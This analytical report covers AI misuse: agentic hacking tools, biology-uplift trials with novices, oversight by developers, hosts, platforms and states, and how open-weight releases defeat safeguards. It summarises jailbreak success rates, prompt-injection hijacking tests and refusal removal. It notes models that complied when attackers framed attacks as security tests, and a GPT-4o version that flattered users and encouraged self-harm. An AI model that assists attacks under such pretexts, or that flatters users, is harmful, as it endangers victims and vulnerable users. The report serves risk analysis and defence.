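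ARTEX is one of several such tools. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a notice about them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to the wide availability of these tools, together with cheap and capable open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services.

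The NCSC found that the agents attacked only familiar weaknesses, using tools any typical attacker could get. It still credited the agents with an "uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. A human attacker might give up on a dull supplier portal after an hour, but an agent can keep trying it along with hundreds of others.

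The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks. It says that the campaigns had begun by October and have hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title does not imply unusually powerful models, because a presidential order tells US agencies to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no culprits and did not specify which American agencies were targets. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which is too vague to compare with last year's number.

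Japan does publish figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. More than half of the 2,094 reports came after the start of September.

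These numbers are consistent with a surge in AI-assisted hacking but don't prove one. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and doesn't name a model. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports. But the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The often-repeated total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

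### The October wave of software flaws

In the same month, developers and security researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, where companies store their code. The disclosures led Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, to re-examine his claim from a few weeks earlier in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

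Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Attacks would have increased, he thought, but the leak would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable. Its weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. People who had predicted a disaster, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, therefore seemed to be wrong.

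On 30 October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was too mild a word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, to use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would first have to get people to visit a malicious website.

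The NCSC's observations support that last point. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's notice three weeks later did report more attacks, but on familiar weaknesses. So the new flaws and the new attacks seem to have been largely separate, at least until late November. AI was helping defenders find previously unknown flaws, while attackers used it to exploit weaknesses that organisations had left unfixed for years.

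This weakens Lambert's original argument in one respect, because "little visible effect" was no longer accurate by the end of November, but it doesn't confirm the predictions of disaster either. As far as investigators can tell, the rise in attacks came mainly from models other than GLM-5.3. The FBI reviewed analyses of ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the others. Attackers favoured them for their balance of ability and low cost, and because they showed no noticeable resistance when the user described the job as a security test. These attackers were content with a model that was good enough and did what they asked, which a debate about when open-weight models would match Mythos could easily miss.

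### Why the model is seldom known

The FBI's finding is unusual because, as Puri notes, reports of AI-assisted crime rarely disclose the specific model. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and the victim of a network break-in sees the commands that reached the network but not the software that wrote them.

Investigators could name the model used by LAMEHUG, malicious software that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified in July 2025. Attackers emailed it to Ukrainian officials in a file disguised as a ministry document. The program contained written descriptions of tasks to carry out on the infected computer and sent them to a language model, which turned them into commands. According to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, it was the first known malware to build a language model into its attack in this way.

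The model was Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 32 billion parameters, just above Puri's limit for a small model, and was well below the frontier at the time. LAMEHUG accessed the model through a service run by Hugging Face, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The CERT-UA report, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), could therefore identify the model from the malware itself. The report linked the attack to APT28, a Russian hacking group, with only moderate confidence.

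Bot Mutiny reports that the attackers' server in the CrowdStrike case intermittently exposed its contents to the internet, including transcripts of what the agents had done. A more careful group might have used the same model without leaving any trace of its use.

The known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers and people who rely on an online service, and under-represent people who run a model privately. So a low count of known crimes committed with small open-weight models is weak evidence that such crimes are rare.

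Even when investigators know which model attackers used, its marginal risk is hard to judge, because they would need to know what the attackers would have done if it had not been released. LAMEHUG's developers could perhaps have written the commands themselves, as malware developers had always done. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, so some of its users might have switched to those if DeepSeek had refused to help.

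### Misuse of closed frontier models

Criminals also misuse the products of the leading developers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Raj notes in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* that the share of banned users Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in a year. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates the more dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they organise the AI's work matters more. This fits the FBI's observation that people with little expertise can now run complex attacks.

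The rise from 33% to 56% could mean that Claude's users became more dangerous, that Claude became more useful to dangerous users, or that Anthropic got better at finding them. The analysis covers only the people Anthropic caught. No equivalent count exists for an open-weight model, because no single company sees all its users. Comparing published cases would make closed models look worse simply because their developers keep records.

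The illegal resellers in the NCSC's notice blur the distinction further. They sell access to AI services outside the developer's terms, so an attacker can use a closed model without opening an account in their own name, but there is still an account the developer can close. Many ARTEX users may also rely on accounts that a provider could close. The software connects to outside providers, and the Flash models' low price matters most to people who pay for each request, so many of the attackers were probably using an online service even though they could have downloaded the weights.

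### What ordinary security would stop

Martin reports that the NCSC said organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, so the usual remedies work against them: installing updates, removing forgotten passwords and keys, and taking systems off the public internet if they don't need to be there. Current attack software is also noisy and so easier to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

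This is more reassuring about the kind of attacks than about their number. Organisations left these weaknesses in place for years because few attackers had the time to look for them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals much the same but make them faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale. David Chismon, who co-wrote the November notice, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

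In its December warning, the FBI advises organisations to have their systems disable stolen passwords and disconnect infected machines automatically, and to let security staff review these actions afterwards. If an intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, waiting for someone to approve each countermeasure may take too long. For an organisation's own AI tools, the FBI recommends human approval first. A tool that reads emails or invoices from outside should not be able to start a payment or change a record without a person checking first, since an attacker can hide instructions in the text.

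Good practice of this kind protects networks, and some of it helps against fraud. A company can require a phone call to a known number before paying a new supplier, and a family can agree on a password for emergencies. But a person whose photograph is already online has no comparable way to stop a stranger from making a sexual image from it.

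## Do such models help beginners towards biological weapons?

The best evidence comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks similar to those in building a virus. People who could use the leading AI models of the time completed the core tasks no more often than people who had only the internet, though they got further with most parts of the work. Open-weight models have since caught up with the models in the trial, so the trial is a poor guide to the models people can download today.

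Researchers can study fraud or hacking by counting incidents. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so researchers have to rely on experiments with harmless materials and on written tests.

### Why test scores are not enough

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments, even in their own specialities. But Luca Righetti recalls in a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, that nobody knew how much such models would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

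A test score shows how well a model answers questions that an expert has written. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry it out by hand. The beginner might also have found the same answer in a textbook or a video. For misuse, the more useful quantity is uplift, which a trial can measure as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it.

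A model can score very well on a test and still have an uplift of 1, which means it makes no difference.

High scores have also become less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer reveal much about what models can do, although newer models are still improving on the hardest ones. Companies could use such tests to help rule out danger when their models did worse than experts, but most frontier models no longer do. Some developers therefore also run trials with people, as Amazon did for its Nova Premier model (*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025).

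The main reason to expect a gap between scores and uplift is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Models also seem to be weaker here. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that they are fairly good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best.

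### The trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

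Every participant received four hours of training in how to use AI models, then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff told participants what to achieve, but they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a stock list. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. For safety, the tasks used low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

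The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site also reports results for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
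| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest to significance. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was wider, at 80% to 63%, and was significant. The evidence is still modest, because Hong and colleagues compared several outcomes and did not adjust for the greater chance of a fluke.

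Only nine people finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 42%, with a 95% credible interval from a 26% decrease to a 162% increase. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

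Signs that AI helped were clearer in participants' progress through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This progress might matter for someone with more than eight weeks, since a person who has got further by that deadline may be closer to finishing.

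Participants didn't find the models especially useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model.

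Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks in this trial. Both figures were too high, and they implied that AI would more than double the success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that this likelihood would rise less than the success rate if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles an attacker faces.

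### The same generation of models helped much more on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some people had only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. AI raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

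On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 28%, beginners without it scored 5%, and experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. On many tests, however, the models scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% alone and beginners using them scored 25%. Beginners sometimes ignored good advice or failed to get it from the model.

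AI gave no advantage on only one set, a long virology design problem. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other sets came from finding and sorting information, and AI helps less once a person has the right document.

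The trial had just 57 participants, and only ten of them took the written tests. Zhang and colleagues state that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of these users may have met refusals without mentioning them, so this is weaker evidence than a direct count of refusals.

Anthropic ran its own planning trials with beginners before it released Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this result contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on the model. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier trials of this type as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

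### Was the problem skill or bad advice?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also tested practical work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's older o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

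In the pilot's preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

The idea that AI gives beginners knowledge but not skill could reconcile the three studies, but it doesn't fit the details of the Active Site trial well. Romero-Severson and colleagues take skill to be the main barrier in biology for most untrained people. In the trial, however, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which experts had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. It did not help with assembling DNA, although that task begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

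*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offers a better explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt at the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical stage. But many had requested several materials at once and then used the wrong ones.

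Of those who reached the practical stage with a workable plan, about 21% succeeded on the original count (12 of 56) and 41% on the new count (12 of 29). The second figure may be too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work. Still, it means that bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that people had blamed on inexperience.

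Developers can correct a model's bad advice by improving the model, which matters for any forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The 2025 models also did much worse on badly written questions, the kind a beginner is likely to ask.

### How long does inexperience protect anyone?

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that hands-on skill was ever much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that laboratory know-how should not be treated as a single category. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a complete procedure takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the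 basic skills, and that these skills are common, citing the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems.

Students in such a competition usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so they don't closely resemble someone working alone and in secret. The Active Site trial is a better test, but it only partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, far more than the organisers had expected. But only 12% of them went on to produce the virus, and few completed all the core tasks.

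The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined person could spend a year on it and write to experts under a false pretext.

### Is the trial out of date?

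All the models in the Active Site trial are now below the frontier, and open-weight models have probably overtaken them. By CAISI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matches the general ability of the leading models at the end of the trial, and GLM-5.2 matches that of a model released almost four months later. General ability is not the same as ability in biology, but SaferAI judged that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier in biology too.

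Open-weight models may still be behind in some skills a beginner needs. *BenchBench-Protocol* reports that the Claude Opus and GPT models did better than open models on tasks about staining and imaging, possibly because they are better at interpreting pictures. A beginner might want this kind of help, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

The trial can still be used to estimate how much an open-weight model of mid-2025 quality would help a beginner. Because the classifiers were off, participants faced fewer obstacles than ordinary customers of a closed model, much like someone who has downloaded a model and removed its refusals. The trial does not cover an attacker who trains a model further on biology. OpenAI has tried to simulate such an attacker with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

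Some developers of smaller models do not test for biological weapons. Apertus 1.5 is a medium-sized open-weight model whose developers assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says they left out biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment, and that they consider such tests important mainly for frontier models. For the weapons they did consider, they tested versions of the model with its refusals removed. None of the recipes they examined was sufficient by itself or added to what is already on the web.

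This is a reasonable choice for a weak model and an attacker working in a kitchen. But the argument about equipment depends on who the attacker is, and anyone can download the model, including people who work in a laboratory. It also doesn't depend on what the model can do, so it would apply equally to a much stronger one.

### Beginners or trained people?

Many critics of the Active Site trial think it should have studied people with training in biology instead of beginners. Someone with a biology degree knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. They are likely to benefit from a new model before beginners do, so a trial with beginners could reveal the danger late. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI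 concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The usual reply is that there are far more beginners. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to. A country of 300 million people would be expected to have 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The biologists would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is quite possible while beginners almost always fail, but it becomes less plausible as models improve. Help to trained people could therefore matter more at first, and help to beginners could matter more later.

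There is little evidence about trained people. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models help biologists with doctorates write better plans, though not fully workable ones. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, all involving scientists, that the company made public in September. The cases show that trained people already use these models for sensitive work, but not whether they are more dangerous than beginners, because Anthropic can report only the cases it notices and a scientist's requests may stand out more than a beginner's.

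Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, agrees that the trial addressed only one kind of threat. He wants researchers to start piloting studies of trained people now, because these will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is harder to judge whether a new design is any good than whether someone has followed an established method.

### What the trial's author would do next

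The trial's most obvious weakness is its small size. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. Righetti still considers the trial very informative. It led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. It also established how well beginners do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and this gives later trials a baseline for comparison.

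He also warns against treating such trials as conclusive. They measure a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. A trial may therefore underestimate how much a model will help users once they have had more practice or other developers have built better tools around it.

Trials also take too long to run before each model release. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than his estimate for one of the leading written tests, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He also wants companies to build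 safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters take months to develop.

This schedule works for closed models. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. Righetti notes that the proposal does not work for irreversible releases. With an open-weight model, the developer would have to run the trial before the release or rely on results from a closed model of similar ability.

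## Who can oversee a user who means harm?

Someone other than the user has to provide the oversight, because a user who means harm, like the clerk with the invented supplier, will approve the harmful result. The candidates are the model's developer, the company that runs or distributes the model, the platform where the results appear, the intended victim and the state. If the user downloads the model and runs it privately, neither the developer nor that company can see what the user does with it, so oversight falls to the platform, the intended victim and the state.

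CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its user. None succeeded. Resisting such attacks protects honest users from criminals, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who is using the model.

### What each overseer can see and stop

The developer of a closed model can observe users best, because every request passes through a service it controls. It can block an answer within seconds, or review an account's activity and close the account. But it sees only the conversation and has to guess what the user will do with the answer. Anthropic says this makes cybersecurity particularly hard to safeguard, because attackers and defenders use many of the same abilities. A request to scan code for weaknesses may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break in.

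Developers therefore also try to find out who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company diverted some requests away from its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Users who lost access this way could regain it by joining its Trusted Access programme.

In a September review of misuse, Anthropic (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and sellers of spyware. All the cases except one of illicit distillation involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are below the company's most capable class, so a developer needs to watch its weaker models too. We can't conclude from these cases that criminals prefer weaker models, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and its strongest models are newer and partly restricted.

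Filters also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A developer that notices the first few failures can close the account before an attempt succeeds, but nobody monitors the attempts of a person who runs the model at home.

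A host may run a model for customers or only distribute its weights. A host that runs an open-weight model as an online service can see the requests, much as the developer of a closed model can, and can filter them or close accounts. But a customer who finds one host too strict can move to another. A host that only distributes weights can see downloads but not how people use the model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The host can stop further downloads quickly, but it can't reach the copies people already have.

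The platform where the results appear, such as an email provider, social network or payment service, sees the message or image and the account that sent it, but seldom the model that made it. Its checks therefore apply equally to every model. An email filter can act before delivery, but a social network may remove a fake image only after someone complains, when other people have already seen it. Banned users can also return by buying accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes merchants who sell old accounts and accounts that have already passed identity checks. Platforms can look for hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, but Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove or forge these with fairly simple processing.

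The intended victim often has the last chance to prevent the harm and may know things that nobody else does, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks. AI can also help victims find and fix software flaws faster, but only if they have the means to use it.

The state has the widest powers. Police often learn about a fraud from the victim, after the money is gone, but a government can act quickly against a closed model if it has jurisdiction over the developer. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the problem was, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. About two weeks later the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after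 19 days, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

Governments have less power over a foreign developer. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then released the weights, and neither government could have ordered the Chinese company to wait.

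Governments do not always publish test results quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do.

### One fraud, with a closed model and a downloaded one

Suppose a fraudster wants a building firm to pay a supplier's next invoice into the fraudster's account. The fraudster has an AI model write to the firm in the supplier's name, announce new bank details and answer any questions.

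If the model is closed, its developer can see a user's request for an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. But honest companies change banks too, and a filter that blocked every such request would annoy many of them. The developer has a better chance of spotting fraud if one account asks for the same email in the names of fifty different suppliers. It can then close the account, though perhaps after some of the emails have gone out. The email provider may notice that the sender's address is new and looks almost like the supplier's. If the message still arrives, the bookkeeper who receives it can call the supplier on a number already on file. If the bookkeeper pays, the bank may be able to freeze the money, provided somebody notices the fraud soon enough. The police can later ask the developer for the account's records.

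If the fraudster has downloaded the model, nobody else sees the request. There is no account to close, and the only records are on the fraudster's computer. Nothing changes for the email provider, the bookkeeper or the bank.

Some invented numbers show what the loss of the developer might mean. Say the developer stops 30% of such frauds, the email provider stops 40% of the remainder, and the phone call stops 80% of what is left. The share that succeeds is then

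(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.8) = 8.4%.

Without the developer it rises to 12%, or about four more successful frauds in every hundred attempts.

With a fake sexual image, a social network takes the place of the email provider, and the victim can't prevent the harm by making a phone call. On the same figures, removing the developer's oversight raises the share of attempts that succeed from 42% to 60%, or 18 more victims per hundred attempts. The developer's oversight therefore matters most for harms that nobody further along can stop. The real difference is probably larger, because a request to undress someone in a photograph is much easier to recognise than a request for a fraudulent email about bank details.

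Bengio and colleagues call this use of several layers "defence-in-depth". The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a fraudster will look for firms that never phone their suppliers.

### Resold access to closed models

Bans and identity checks work only if the developer knows who its customers are. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who take over other people's AI accounts or exploit free trial credits, then sell the access at a profit. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers in China offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Resellers keep prices down partly by using stolen credentials and partly by substituting other models, so some buyers who think they are using Claude may be using a weaker model.

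Many people who buy access to models through resellers probably mean no harm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes much of the demand to researchers and students who live where developers don't offer their models, or who can't afford them. Using a reseller is therefore not in itself a sign of bad intent, which makes criminals harder to pick out. The developer can still see the requests, but it connects them with the wrong person. When it closes a reseller's account, it may cut off many buyers at once, and they can go to another seller.

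Fraudulent access can happen on a very large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in a statement quoted by Commsrisk. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. Anthropic's identity checks did not keep these accounts out, but Anthropic later used its records to link them.

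### Do open-weight models refuse harmful requests?

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is part of the weights, so it stays with the model when people download it, but it works poorly even before anyone alters the model.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then asked it to build working exploits for ten software flaws, and it never refused. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

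GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's evaluation. According to The Next Web, it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on whether the user states a criminal purpose than on the task itself. In that case, its refusals would stop criminals who reveal their purpose, but perhaps few others.

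In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But three attacks that required little skill got past its refusals in 98% to 100% of cases, and the answers were still detailed and competent. One of the attacks was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model. The testers, from the research organisation FAR.AI, used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters and monitoring, so the failure wasn't due to the model being downloadable. Either DeepSeek hadn't added these safeguards, or they didn't work.

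UK AISI and CAISI give no refusal rate for Kimi K3. They ran only a limited set of tests on it, so their finding does not show how the model would respond to an openly criminal request.

GLM-5.3 came with more protection. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its results don't show that closed models in general are secure. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, however, xAI and Google can repair them for every user. Anthropic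 invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 so that it can review them.

### What ends when a developer publishes the weights

Monitoring, filters, bans, identity checks and withdrawal all depend on controlling access to the model. The developer can monitor requests only if they pass through its service. A filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too. Bans and identity checks require user accounts.

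A developer can withdraw a model only if it can reach every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way.

A developer that regrets a release can publish a safer model, but people who want the old one can keep using it. Struppek and colleagues note that a jailbreak that works on a published model will work on existing copies indefinitely. The developer therefore has to get the safeguards right before release. CAISI tested only what people could get from GLM-5.2 by typing requests. Users can also remove the model's refusals altogether, so CAISI regards its results as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse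 the model.

### What developers and hosts can still do

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing texts on certain subjects from its training data. A user who then removes the model's refusals has less dangerous knowledge to draw on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports an experiment with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the University of Oxford. Filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective against deliberate retraining as safeguards added afterwards, with no significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

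Casper and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, which found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better when developers remove a whole field of science than when they target a narrow topic or a habit such as offensive language. It might therefore help against biological weapons. It's much less clear that it could help against hacking, because programmers need to understand security flaws to fix them. It wouldn't help against fraud, because writing a dishonest business letter takes the same skills as writing an honest one.

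Developers can also train a model to resist later alteration, but this is the weakest of the methods. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current versions of this protection in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining will defeat any such protection, so developers can at most increase the amount needed.

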